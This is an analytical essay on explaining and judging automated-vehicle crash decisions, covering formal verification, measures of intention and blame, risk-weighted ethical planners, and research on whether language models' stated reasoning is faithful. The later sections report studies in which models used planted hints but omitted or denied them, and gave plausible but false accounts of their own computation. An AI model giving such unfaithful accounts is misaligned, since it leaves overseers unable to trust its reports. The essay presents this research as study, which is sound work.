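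The log contains only what the software registered. If sunlight on the other car's lamp fooled the camera, soid would start from a signal the driver never gave. A manufacturer could also alter a log after a crash. The researchers assume that the log and the program match the real event, and suggest secure logging methods to support this assumption.

The investigator also needs the version of the program that was running at the time, with its trained values and settings. A copy taken from the fleet later may be the wrong version, since Waymo, for example, changed its software for school buses on all its affected cars within a few months. The law determines whether an investigator can get a copy. A dishonest company could also write code that detects a test and behaves better during it, as the engine software of some diesel cars did in emissions tests.

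soid further assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Driving software often runs many processes at once under tight deadlines. In the invented case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, the planner may have run out of time before it computed a path to the left. A proof that ignored the deadline could show that the program would have compared both paths, which is what the code says but not what the car did that day.

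In the philosopher David Lewis's influential theory, a claim about what would have happened depends on the possible situations most similar to the real one. Judson and colleagues considered building a measure of similarity into soid but thought it too hard to define, so they trust the investigator to choose suitable scenes. The two sides in a lawsuit would have reason to dispute that choice, because a wider set of scenes makes it easier to get a yes to "might it have waited?" and harder to get a yes to "would it have waited?" A manufacturer's lawyer could ask the first question about a very wide set, the relatives' lawyer could ask the second, and each could obtain a proof.

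If an investigator accidentally describes an impossible scene, with the other car both inside and outside the junction, no values satisfy φ, so none can make the formula false. The answer is then yes to both "would it have braked?" and "would it have accelerated?" She should first check that the family contains at least one scene.

Despite these limits, soid's answers are still useful as evidence because a second investigator with the same log and program can repeat every question and add her own. Investigators can't do this with a paragraph the car generated about its own decision.

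### Large neural networks

Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks, which have many layers of artificial neurons, for future work. This is a serious gap because modern driving systems use these networks to recognise objects, and some use a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands.

One obstacle is the number of routes through the program. A common type of artificial neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on, so each neuron adds a two-way branch. Three neurons allow up to eight routes, and 300 allow up to 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though many of those routes can never occur.

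Specialised verifiers calculate limits instead of listing the routes. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, and a neuron that replaces negative values with 0 outputs something between 0 and 2. The verifier carries such limits from layer to layer to the output. The limits tend to widen on the way, so a verifier might prove only that the car would have steered somewhere between hard left and hard right, which rules out no steering direction. It can then split the problem into smaller cases and try again, but that takes time.

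The other obstacle is stating the question. In soid, the investigator changes the other car's signal by editing one value, but a high-definition camera image consists of about six million numbers, none of which stands for "cyclist". Verifiers can check that small changes to the pixels don't affect the steering, but removing a cyclist changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. Proving that a pedestrian's age made no difference is difficult for the same reason, though soid could in principle prove it for a program that has age as an input.

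*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses both problems by encoding images in a much smaller space. The method divides that space into regions, each corresponding to a set of control actions, so a person can see how inputs relate to outputs. It then connects the driving network to this space and gives the combined system to a standard verifier, along with a formal statement of the property to prove. Such a proof can cover only scenes that the encoding represents. An encoding learned from ordinary driving may poorly represent a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

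Research is moving quickly. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) deals with proofs about networks that predict how a scene will develop, and *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) with proofs of how a network will steer in conditions that no actual drive covered. Still, no published work appears to have proved answers to an investigator's "would" questions for the complete driving network of a car in commercial service.

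For now, an investigator could take the network's logged outputs as given and query the conventional code that acts on them. Uber's one-second pause and braking limits were rules in such code, and soid's approach suits them well, although nobody has tried it on a program as large as Uber's. She would have to examine the network separately, by editing the recorded scene and rerunning it many times. That yields good evidence but not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on how realistic the edited scenes are.

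### Putting a number on intention

soid leaves it to the investigator to call a car reasonable or crash-seeking. Several of the same researchers have also tried to measure the difference. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare a car's driving with that of an imaginary car that does everything it can to cause the collision.

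Their method needs a model of the street that gives the probability of each next state after each action. From any state, a program calculates three probabilities of a collision. P_max is the probability if the car drives in the way most likely to cause one, P_min is the probability if it drives in the way least likely to, and P_car is the probability with the car's actual software. The intention-quotient is

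ρ = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient runs from 0, for a car that avoids the collision as well as possible, to 1, for a car that does as much as possible to cause it. The denominator is the scope of agency, or how much difference the driving could make. If P_max is 0.9, P_min is 0.1 and P_car is 0.7, the scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If P_min were instead 0.8 and P_car 0.875, the quotient would still be 0.075 / 0.1 = 0.75, but the scope would be only 0.1. Any way of driving would then probably have led to the collision, so a reader could infer little about the car from the quotient.

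The researchers tried this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk, on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. To draw a conclusion, they required a scope of at least 0.5 and a quotient of either at least 0.75, as evidence of intention, or at most 0.25, as evidence against it. The recorded sequence had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's hesitancy and the truck. With 20 variations added, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, which counted as evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally. A second car's quotient settled at about 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 sequences. A third car's quotient was 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention.

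A high quotient shows that a car drove much as a crash-seeking car would have, but a car that ignored pedestrians altogether might drive that way too. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept that they have no access to what the car "believes", which is one reason they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

The measure has a worse problem when the car must choose between harms. In the invented case, the car will certainly hit the pedestrian if it stays in its lane and certainly miss him if it steers into the cyclist, so P_max is 1 and P_min is 0. The car stays in its lane, which makes the quotient and the scope both 1, the strongest possible evidence that it meant to hit the pedestrian. If it had steered left, the same calculation would have indicated that it meant to hit the cyclist.

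The analyst can avoid this by excluding some driving policies from the comparison, as the researchers did with cars that stop when nobody is near. If she excludes every policy that hits the cyclist, all the remaining ones hit the pedestrian, so the scope falls to zero and she finds no intention. But by excluding those policies, she decides that steering at the cyclist was not an acceptable option, which is what the relatives are asking about. Cano Córdoba and colleagues plan to extend the method to agents with conflicting aims.

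*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in a way that handles this case better. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Suppose the car compares the expected harm to each person and gives slightly more weight to the cyclist. If the pedestrian was going to die whatever the car did, the car would still have stayed in its lane to spare the cyclist, so it did not intend his death. If the cyclist was going to be safe whatever the car did, the car would have steered left, so it did intend to spare her.

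Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent values, and the result changes if the car was only following a rule about lanes. The result also depends on how the analyst describes the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts from five people onto a side track, where it hits one person. In one version, the side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley stops only because it hits him. The person who diverted it intended his death if the model treats the impact and the death as a single event, but intended only the impact if the model treats them as separate events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

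### Degrees of blame

The same paper defines a degree of blameworthiness, which doesn't require intention. It compares the action a with an alternative a′. Let δ be the amount by which a made the bad outcome more likely than a′ would have (or zero if it didn't), and let c be the cost of each action. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The overall degree of blame is the highest value that any alternative gives. The fraction reduces the blame when the better action would have been costly. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life gets little blame for the death.

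Suppose a car follows a rule like Uber's one-second pause and, to use invented figures, a pedestrian in its path dies with probability 0.5 if the car pauses and 0.2 if it brakes at once, so δ is 0.3. Braking at once risks injuring the passenger and the driver behind, and the analyst gives it a cost of 4 and the pause a cost of 0. The blameworthiness of the pause is 0.3 × (5 − 4) / 5 = 0.06 if N is 5, but 0.3 × (40 − 4) / 40 = 0.27 if N is 40, even though the events and costs are the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N expresses how much cost should matter and that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

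Someone also has to decide which probabilities to use. If engineers thought that only one alarm in ten was real, they would put δ at 0.03 for each alarm, and almost no blame would remain. Under the paper's account, agents do not escape blame this way. A drunk driver may believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may not know that a drug is dangerous because he never read the warnings. In such cases the account would use the probability that the person ought to have had. For the pause, that is the share of alarms that competent testing would have shown to be real, and someone has to decide how much testing competence required.

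Since the definition depends on what people could expect before they acted, a company can apply it before anyone is hurt. Engineers who had to write down the costs, the probabilities and N before releasing a braking rule would leave investigators a record of how they weighed a passenger's bruises against a pedestrian's life.

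## A planner that records how it weighed the people at risk

Engineers who write down costs and probabilities before releasing a car can also program the car to use them in calculations on the road and save the results. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) proposed software that would choose between crashes this way. In his main example, a bus veers into the path of an automated car on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but will probably lead to a worse crash than hitting the bus head-on.

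Goodall scored each path X by multiplying the severity s of every possible outcome x by its probability and adding up the results:

f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

The car takes the path with the lowest score. The hardest technical problem is estimating the probabilities, while assigning the severities is the hardest moral one. If engineers measured severity by insurance costs, the car would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If they used likely injury instead, it would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which penalises the person who took precautions.

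Goodall suggested introducing such software in three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would openly agree on rules, such as preferring injury to death and protecting vulnerable road users first. If the rules conflicted or gave no answer, the car would brake and evade. In the second phase, a neural network would learn from people's judgements of crashes within those rules. In the third, the car would express its decisions in ordinary language, because engineers can't correct a network if they can't tell why it acted as it did.

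*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that comes close to the first phase. The planner estimates how much risk each possible path puts on each person nearby, then compares the paths with a weighted formula. The software therefore computes the figures that determine the choice and can save them. According to the project's public code page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the planner saves logs by default and comes with a script that extracts the risk values.

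### Estimating the risk to each person

Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of paths for the next two seconds, with different speeds and positions on the road. For each path, it gives each road user a risk

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm that the collision would do, from 0 to 1.

To estimate p, a neural network predicts where each road user will be at every tenth of a second. Each prediction is a probability distribution that peaks at the most likely position. The share of the distribution that overlaps the car's outline is p, the probability of a collision. The planner calculates p × H for each moment and uses the highest value as that person's risk on that path.

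The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. If A has mass m_A and speed v_A, B has mass m_B and speed v_B, and they collide at angle α, the change in A's speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, using curves fitted to American crash records. One curve covers everyone without a vehicle around them. The curves for vehicle occupants also depend on which side of the vehicle takes the impact.

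The model has no input for age or sex, in keeping with the German and European bans on weighing people by personal characteristics. It also has no information about how many people are in another vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against lifelong injury, so a log of these values could show that the car predicted somebody would be badly hurt, but not that it predicted a death.

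### Five principles in one formula

The planner first applies a cap on acceptable risk. If any paths are physically possible, free of predicted collisions and below the cap, the planner considers only those and compares them by both risk and travel time. If none qualify, it compares the next best group of paths by risk alone.

Four other principles determine the risk cost of each path:

- Lowest total risk, which the paper calls the Bayes principle, is the average of everyone's risk.
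- Equality is the average difference between the risks of any two people.
- Protection of the worst-off, or maximin, is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher John Rawls.
- Responsibility is a discount on the risk of a person who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral dissertation, combines them as

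J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) Σ r_i R_i

Here n is the number of road users, each w is a weight, J_B, J_E and J_M are the first three costs, and r_i is person i's degree of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1. (A misprint in the 2022 paper makes the last term cancel the first.) Since J_B is the sum of the risks divided by n, the first and last terms add up to (w_B / n) Σ (1 − r_i) R_i. If a pedestrian has a responsibility of 0.3, the planner counts 70% of her risk towards this total. Because r_i stays below 1, increasing her risk never lowers the total.

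Geisslinger combined several principles because each can give strange results when used alone. Minimising total risk favours giving one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm over giving two people a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6. Equality favours certain disaster for two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them. Protecting the worst-off favours certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% chance of the greatest harm for each of them. The last example is weaker because many people would make the same choice.

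To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area that each person could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner treats the person as responsible. Drivers also carry a little responsibility for the mass of their vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone running for his life, and they left the values of r_i for later research.

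### Two thousand simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and others made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, which made the scenes repeatable but some crashes unrealistic. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because only the car could avoid a collision.

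They weighted the remaining principles equally and found that the car's own risk was similar to its risk under the selfish planner, while the risk to others was lower, especially to pedestrians and cyclists. In his dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights of 0.53 for the total, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, and also tried each principle alone. The table adds up the harm values from all the simulated crashes. Harm to others includes harm to vulnerable road users.

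| Planner | Own car | Others | Vulnerable road users | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Mixed weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Lowest total only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Even the selfish planner did far less harm than the one that ignored risk. Moving from selfish to mixed weights more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users and slightly increased the harm to the car's occupants, but it reduced the overall harm by only 2%. The planner whose only principle was to protect the worst-off took no account of probability, which is presumably why it harmed vulnerable road users about three times as much as the planner that minimised total harm.

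The results give little reason to prefer the mixture to the lowest total alone. The mixture caused slightly less harm to vulnerable road users and slightly more overall, but differences that small could be due to chance, since Geisslinger and colleagues say they had little accident data. A manufacturer could still defend the mixture as fairer, but it couldn't claim on this evidence that it saves people.

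In most individual scenes, the selfish and mixed planners' paths look almost the same, so an investigator who only watched a car drive could easily fail to tell which planner it was using, but the logged weights would show it at once.

Capping risk made more difference than changing from selfish to mixed weights. In one scene, a cap of one in ten million kept the car behind a slow scooter when it would otherwise have overtaken into oncoming traffic. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) reports that lower caps can reduce risk, but in the dissertation, lowering the cap further did not always reduce harm. With the mixed planner, a cap of one in 100,000 reduced overall harm from 15.21 to 12.00, while a cap of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to slow or stationary cars, which can cause crashes in a simulation where nobody else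 reacts to them.

Nobody tested the planner in a real car for this work. On a laptop, the prototype took about 2.7 milliseconds per path, so 100 paths took more than a quarter of a second, but a new plan was due every tenth of a second. Predicting other road users' movements took additional time. Geisslinger expects faster code to solve this.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the same principles to reinforcement learning, using average risk, equality and the risk to the worst-off as costs, and compares this "ethical" mode with a selfish one. The costs shape the software during training, but the trained network need not calculate them before it acts. If it doesn't, a log of those costs would be weaker evidence of why it chose a path.

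*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticizes existing planners for assessing risk only from the automated car's perspective. The researchers built a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, and found that the others' estimates of risk generally differed from the car's. Their car drove conservatively when other people would have found its plans hard to predict. The risk figure for a cyclist in the Munich planner's log is therefore the car's estimate, and she might have had good reason to estimate it differently.

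### A choice that depends on one weight

In a variant of the invented case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, the collisions are uncertain and the car carries a passenger. Braking in lane puts a risk of 0.30 on the pedestrian and none on anyone else. Swerving puts a risk of 0.20 on the cyclist and 0.20 on the passenger.

| Action | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
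|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The lowest total favours braking, and protecting the worst-off favours swerving. If the total has weight w and the highest individual risk has weight 1 − w, the costs are

braking: 0.30w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30

swerving: 0.40w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.20w

Swerving and braking are equal at w = 0.5. The car swerves below that value and brakes above it. At w = 0.6, braking wins by 0.30 to 0.32.

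With these figures in the log, an investigator can use arithmetic to find why the car braked rather than swerved, without running the driving software again. If the passenger's risk had been just under 0.17, swerving would have had the lower cost. With nobody in the car, the cost of swerving would have been only 0.20. So the car hit the pedestrian partly because the planner counted the risk to its passenger. That answers the relatives' question much more precisely than the Tempe log could have.

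However, the log records only the value of w, 0.6, and no reason for choosing it. Someone would have to argue that a lower total matters enough to justify leaving one person with 50% more risk than anyone would face if the car swerved.

The number also means little without the formula. The Munich planner averages the risks instead of adding them, and its term for the worst-off uses the greatest harm regardless of probability. If only the averaging is applied to the example, the three people face an average risk of 0.10 if the car brakes and about 0.13 if it swerves, and the choice flips at w = 0.75. At w = 0.6, the car now swerves, although nobody's risk has changed.

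Averaging also makes the result depend on people who are in no danger. Suppose w is 0.8 and the car detects seven more people on the pavement, all at zero risk. They lower both averages but leave the highest individual risks unchanged. The planner's cost for braking falls from 0.14 to 0.084, and its cost for swerving falls from about 0.147 to 0.072, so the car swerves where it would have braked if the pavement had been empty. If it then hit the cyclist, that reason would be hard to explain to her family. The Munich formula has the same weakness, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the greatest harm.

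### When the margin is smaller than the error

In the first version of the example, with w at 0.6, the planner chooses braking only if the pedestrian's risk is below 0.32. The estimate is 0.30, so a true risk about 7% higher would reverse the choice. If the estimate came from multiplying a collision probability of 0.50 by a harm of 0.60, a true collision probability of 0.54 would also reverse it. If errors in the pedestrian's risk follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other figures are exact, the true risk is above 0.32 about a quarter of the time.

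A manufacturer couldn't then justify braking as the less harmful option, even by its own formula. It would have to say that the car could not reliably determine which option was better, and defend what the car does in such cases. Goodall's fallback of braking and evading is one rule. Another is to stay in the lane unless swerving is better by a set margin. Either rule could be reasonable, but the manufacturer would have to justify it separately.

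The margin also depends on the weight. At w = 0.9, the planner assigns swerving a cost of 0.38, and the pedestrian's risk would have to be about 27% higher to reverse the choice. Investigators therefore need both each estimate and its error.

The Munich planner's collision probabilities reflect uncertainty about where people will go, but not errors in detecting them or in locating the car. Geisslinger also notes that the predicted positions spread beyond the part of the road where vehicles can drive, which makes the probabilities too low. Someone reading a logged value of 0.30 couldn't detect either problem from it. With predictions like those in Tempe, the planner would probably have given Elaine Herzberg a risk close to zero, and the log would have accurately recorded how the car used that badly wrong number.

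### Who should set the weights

The manufacturer knows the software best, but it has a reason to favour the passenger, who is its customer. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred a car that would protect them first. Goodall warned that a manufacturer could hide such favouritism in a neural network, where it might be detectable only from long-term crash trends. A visible weight is easier to check, although a manufacturer could still bias the harm estimates that the weight multiplies.

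A regulator could set the same weights for every manufacturer and publish its reasons, but German law sets no such weights. Geisslinger doubts that authorities could force companies to use a particular algorithm. He suggests requiring companies to disclose how they meet ethical requirements, or testing their cars in situations where the principles conflict. Disclosure could expose trade secrets, and it would help little if nobody could interpret the software.

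Another option is to ask the public. The best-known attempt is the *Moral Machine* survey, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Its website showed people a car that was certain to kill one of two groups and asked which group it should spare. The groups could differ in number, age, sex and other features. The survey collected about 40 million decisions, most of which favoured humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues argued that rules made by experts would be of little use if the public rejected them.

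Critics objected to the survey's focus on features such as age and sex. The respondents were also volunteers, not a representative sample. In a 2020 reply in *Nature*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that most people, when a survey gave them the option, wanted cars to treat human lives equally. A more basic problem for setting w is that the *Moral Machine* asked about deaths that were certain, so its answers don't show how people would trade a lower total risk against a lower risk for the person worst off.

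Geisslinger designed a survey to find that out. He asked people to choose, as uninvolved observers, between risks to two strangers, an idea he took from Rawls. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second safe. Option B gives the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1, the maximum. The total risk is 0.48 either way. A spreads the risk less equally, but B could cause the worse injury, so anyone who chooses A gives the worst-off more weight than equality. Nine such answers narrow down a person's three weights.

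Some set of weights perfectly fitted the answers of 81% of the 247 participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. The average weights were 53.5% for the total, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality, and Geisslinger used them for the mixed planner in his simulations. If equality is left out, the total has about 61% of the remaining weight. A manufacturer might cite that figure in support of w = 0.6, although the survey assumed a formula that averages risks. In the averaged version of the example, a weight of 0.61 makes the car swerve.

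The sample was also small and unrepresentative. Geisslinger advertised the survey on LinkedIn and in the journal article, and about 80% of the participants were men, mostly young and German. Their weights varied widely, especially for the worst-off. He accepts that an average of such different views is a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests asking people whether they could accept a proposed setting.

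Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, and a majority might well choose weights that are unfair to cyclists. The regulator seems best placed to set the weights, since it doesn't profit from the choice and people can challenge its decisions in public. It could use surveys as evidence and, if no single value is defensible, set a range. A manufacturer would then have to show that its weight was within the range and explain why it chose that value.

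### Recording objections instead of weights

Some computer scientists represent a decision as a dispute between arguments. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed drawing arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows. An argument stands if no other argument attacks it, or if arguments on its side defeat its attackers. In 2002 Trevor Bench-Capon added values. In his version, an attack fails if the argument under attack rests on a value ranked above the attacker's (Jeromela, 2019, *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework*).

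The choice between braking and swerving might involve three arguments:

- Brake, because that gives the lowest total risk.
- Swerve, because then nobody's risk is as high as 0.30.
- Don't swerve, because the cyclist is in no danger unless the car steers at her. The value here is the protection of uninvolved people.

The first two arguments attack each other, and the third attacks the second. If the total ranks above the worst-off, the case for braking defeats the case for swerving. If the worst-off ranks above the total but below the protection of uninvolved people, the third argument defeats the case for swerving, so braking still wins. Swerving wins only if protecting the worst-off ranks above both other values, so braking wins in four of the six possible rankings.

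A record of this kind would show the relatives which objections failed to overturn the decision and which ranking would have reversed it. It can also include the claim that the cyclist was uninvolved. The weighted formula in the example has no term for that, and the Munich planner accounts for it only partly, by giving less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger.

The argument record leaves out the size of the risks. Risks of 0.30 and 0.29 would produce the same attacks as risks of 0.30 and 0.01, unless someone wrote separate arguments for large and small differences. Someone also has to supply the arguments, so the record can't include an objection that nobody entered. The ranking of values needs a defence, just as w does.

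Bench-Capon's method distinguishes conclusions that hold under every ranking from those that hold only under some. A weighted planner could do something similar by logging the range of weights that would have led to the same choice. In the first version of the example, that range is everything above 0.5. If one option had both the lower total and the lower highest risk, it would win at every weight, and nobody would need to defend a particular value of w.

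The two kinds of record could also appear together, with the planner choosing by cost and another program turning the choice into arguments. The arguments would then be a stated rationale, and the car might have braked even if all of them had failed. The record would give the operative reason only if the car's action depended on which arguments prevailed.

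## Rationales written by language models and driving models

After a fatal crash, a family is more likely to receive a one-sentence explanation than a table of risks and weights. A language model, which is software trained to continue text, can easily write one, such as "The car braked in its lane because a cyclist was riding in the lane to its left." The Munich planner uses the weights it logs to select a path, but a sentence like this may have played no part in the selection, and its wording wouldn't show whether it had. In the simulated junction crash, the reasonable car and the crash-seeking car could have produced identical rationales.

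Researchers call a written rationale faithful to the extent that it names the considerations that produced the output. Many language models now write out their steps before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Because this text comes first, it could help produce the answer, which an explanation written afterwards could not do. Researchers can test whether the chain of thought actually affects the answer.

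### Planting a hint

Nobody can yet simply read off a large model's operative reasons from its billions of internal values. Researchers therefore often supply a reason themselves and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
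3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as the cause.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 30 of 100 answers switch and the reasoning for 12 of those 30 acknowledges the hint, the rate is 40%. The other 70 answers don't count because the hint didn't visibly change them.

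In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, they showed the models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to answer (A) to a new question and wrote a plausible argument for it. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by up to 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers checked 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

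Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested the faithfulness of two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models used a hint but denied seeing one.

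Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
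| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint when it suggested that they had already given the answer. A request to explain what a car has just done is rather similar, since it also presents the decision as settled.

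These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledging them. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A manufacturer's claim that its model has a faithfulness rate of 80% would therefore tell us little unless the manufacturer also described the hints and the judge.

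Which text an investigator gets to read also matters. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that handed over only its model's final statement could therefore leave out the passage that named the real influence. Even the full chain of thought may not be enough. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

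Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No explanation lists every influence, and a model might use the hint to choose an answer and then genuinely work through the reasons for it. This is a fair defence of the chain of thought as a partial account, but it helps less with a contrastive question like the relatives'. In these tests, the hint is by design what makes the two answers differ, so a rationale that omits it doesn't answer that question, even if everything in it is true.

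*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary yes-or-no questions without added hints. One sign of it is that a model answers "yes" to two questions that cannot both have that answer, and argues differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### A correct explanation of the wrong process

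In another 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the total, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

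The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and learned to add in some other way. Its description is unfaithful but mathematically correct, so anyone who follows it can confirm that 95 is right. An unfaithful rationale can therefore still justify an answer if the reader can check every step independently.

Suppose a car's written rationale is that it compared both paths and found braking less dangerous. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the software made the comparison, and if it didn't, the rationale makes the choice seem more careful than it was.

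### Moral verdicts that depend on the wording

After a collision, a lawyer, a journalist or the manufacturer might ask a chatbot whether the car's choice was right. The answer can depend on how they word the question. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several leading language models and to human participants. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than the people did. Unlike the people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

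In the invented case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, somebody could ask such a model whether the car should have stayed in its lane. "No" would mean that the car should have steered at the cyclist, and the model might support this with an argument about the pedestrian's life. If the question were whether the car should have left its lane, "no" would mean that it was right to brake, and the model might argue that the cyclist had been in no danger. Both arguments could be respectable. But the facts are the same, so the verdict changes because of the wording, which neither argument mentions.

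A model's rationale doesn't always change when its verdict does. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) compared positive and negative wordings of the same dilemmas. The models' positions shifted with the wording, they sounded confident either way, and their stated reasoning sometimes didn't match their stated verdict. If the verdict changes but the reasons don't, those reasons can't have determined which option the model chose.

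*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models, keeping the moral conflict the same while changing how the story was told and how the question was asked. The models' verdicts were fairly stable when only surface details changed, but much less stable when the story was told from a different point of view. Changing the format of the question flipped the most verdicts. Formats differed, for example, in whether the model had to pick a label or could give advice freely, and in whether it gave its verdict before or after its explanation. Such changes sometimes determined whether the model blamed the narrator. A manufacturer could exploit this by telling the story from inside the car and trying several formats until one produced a favourable opinion.

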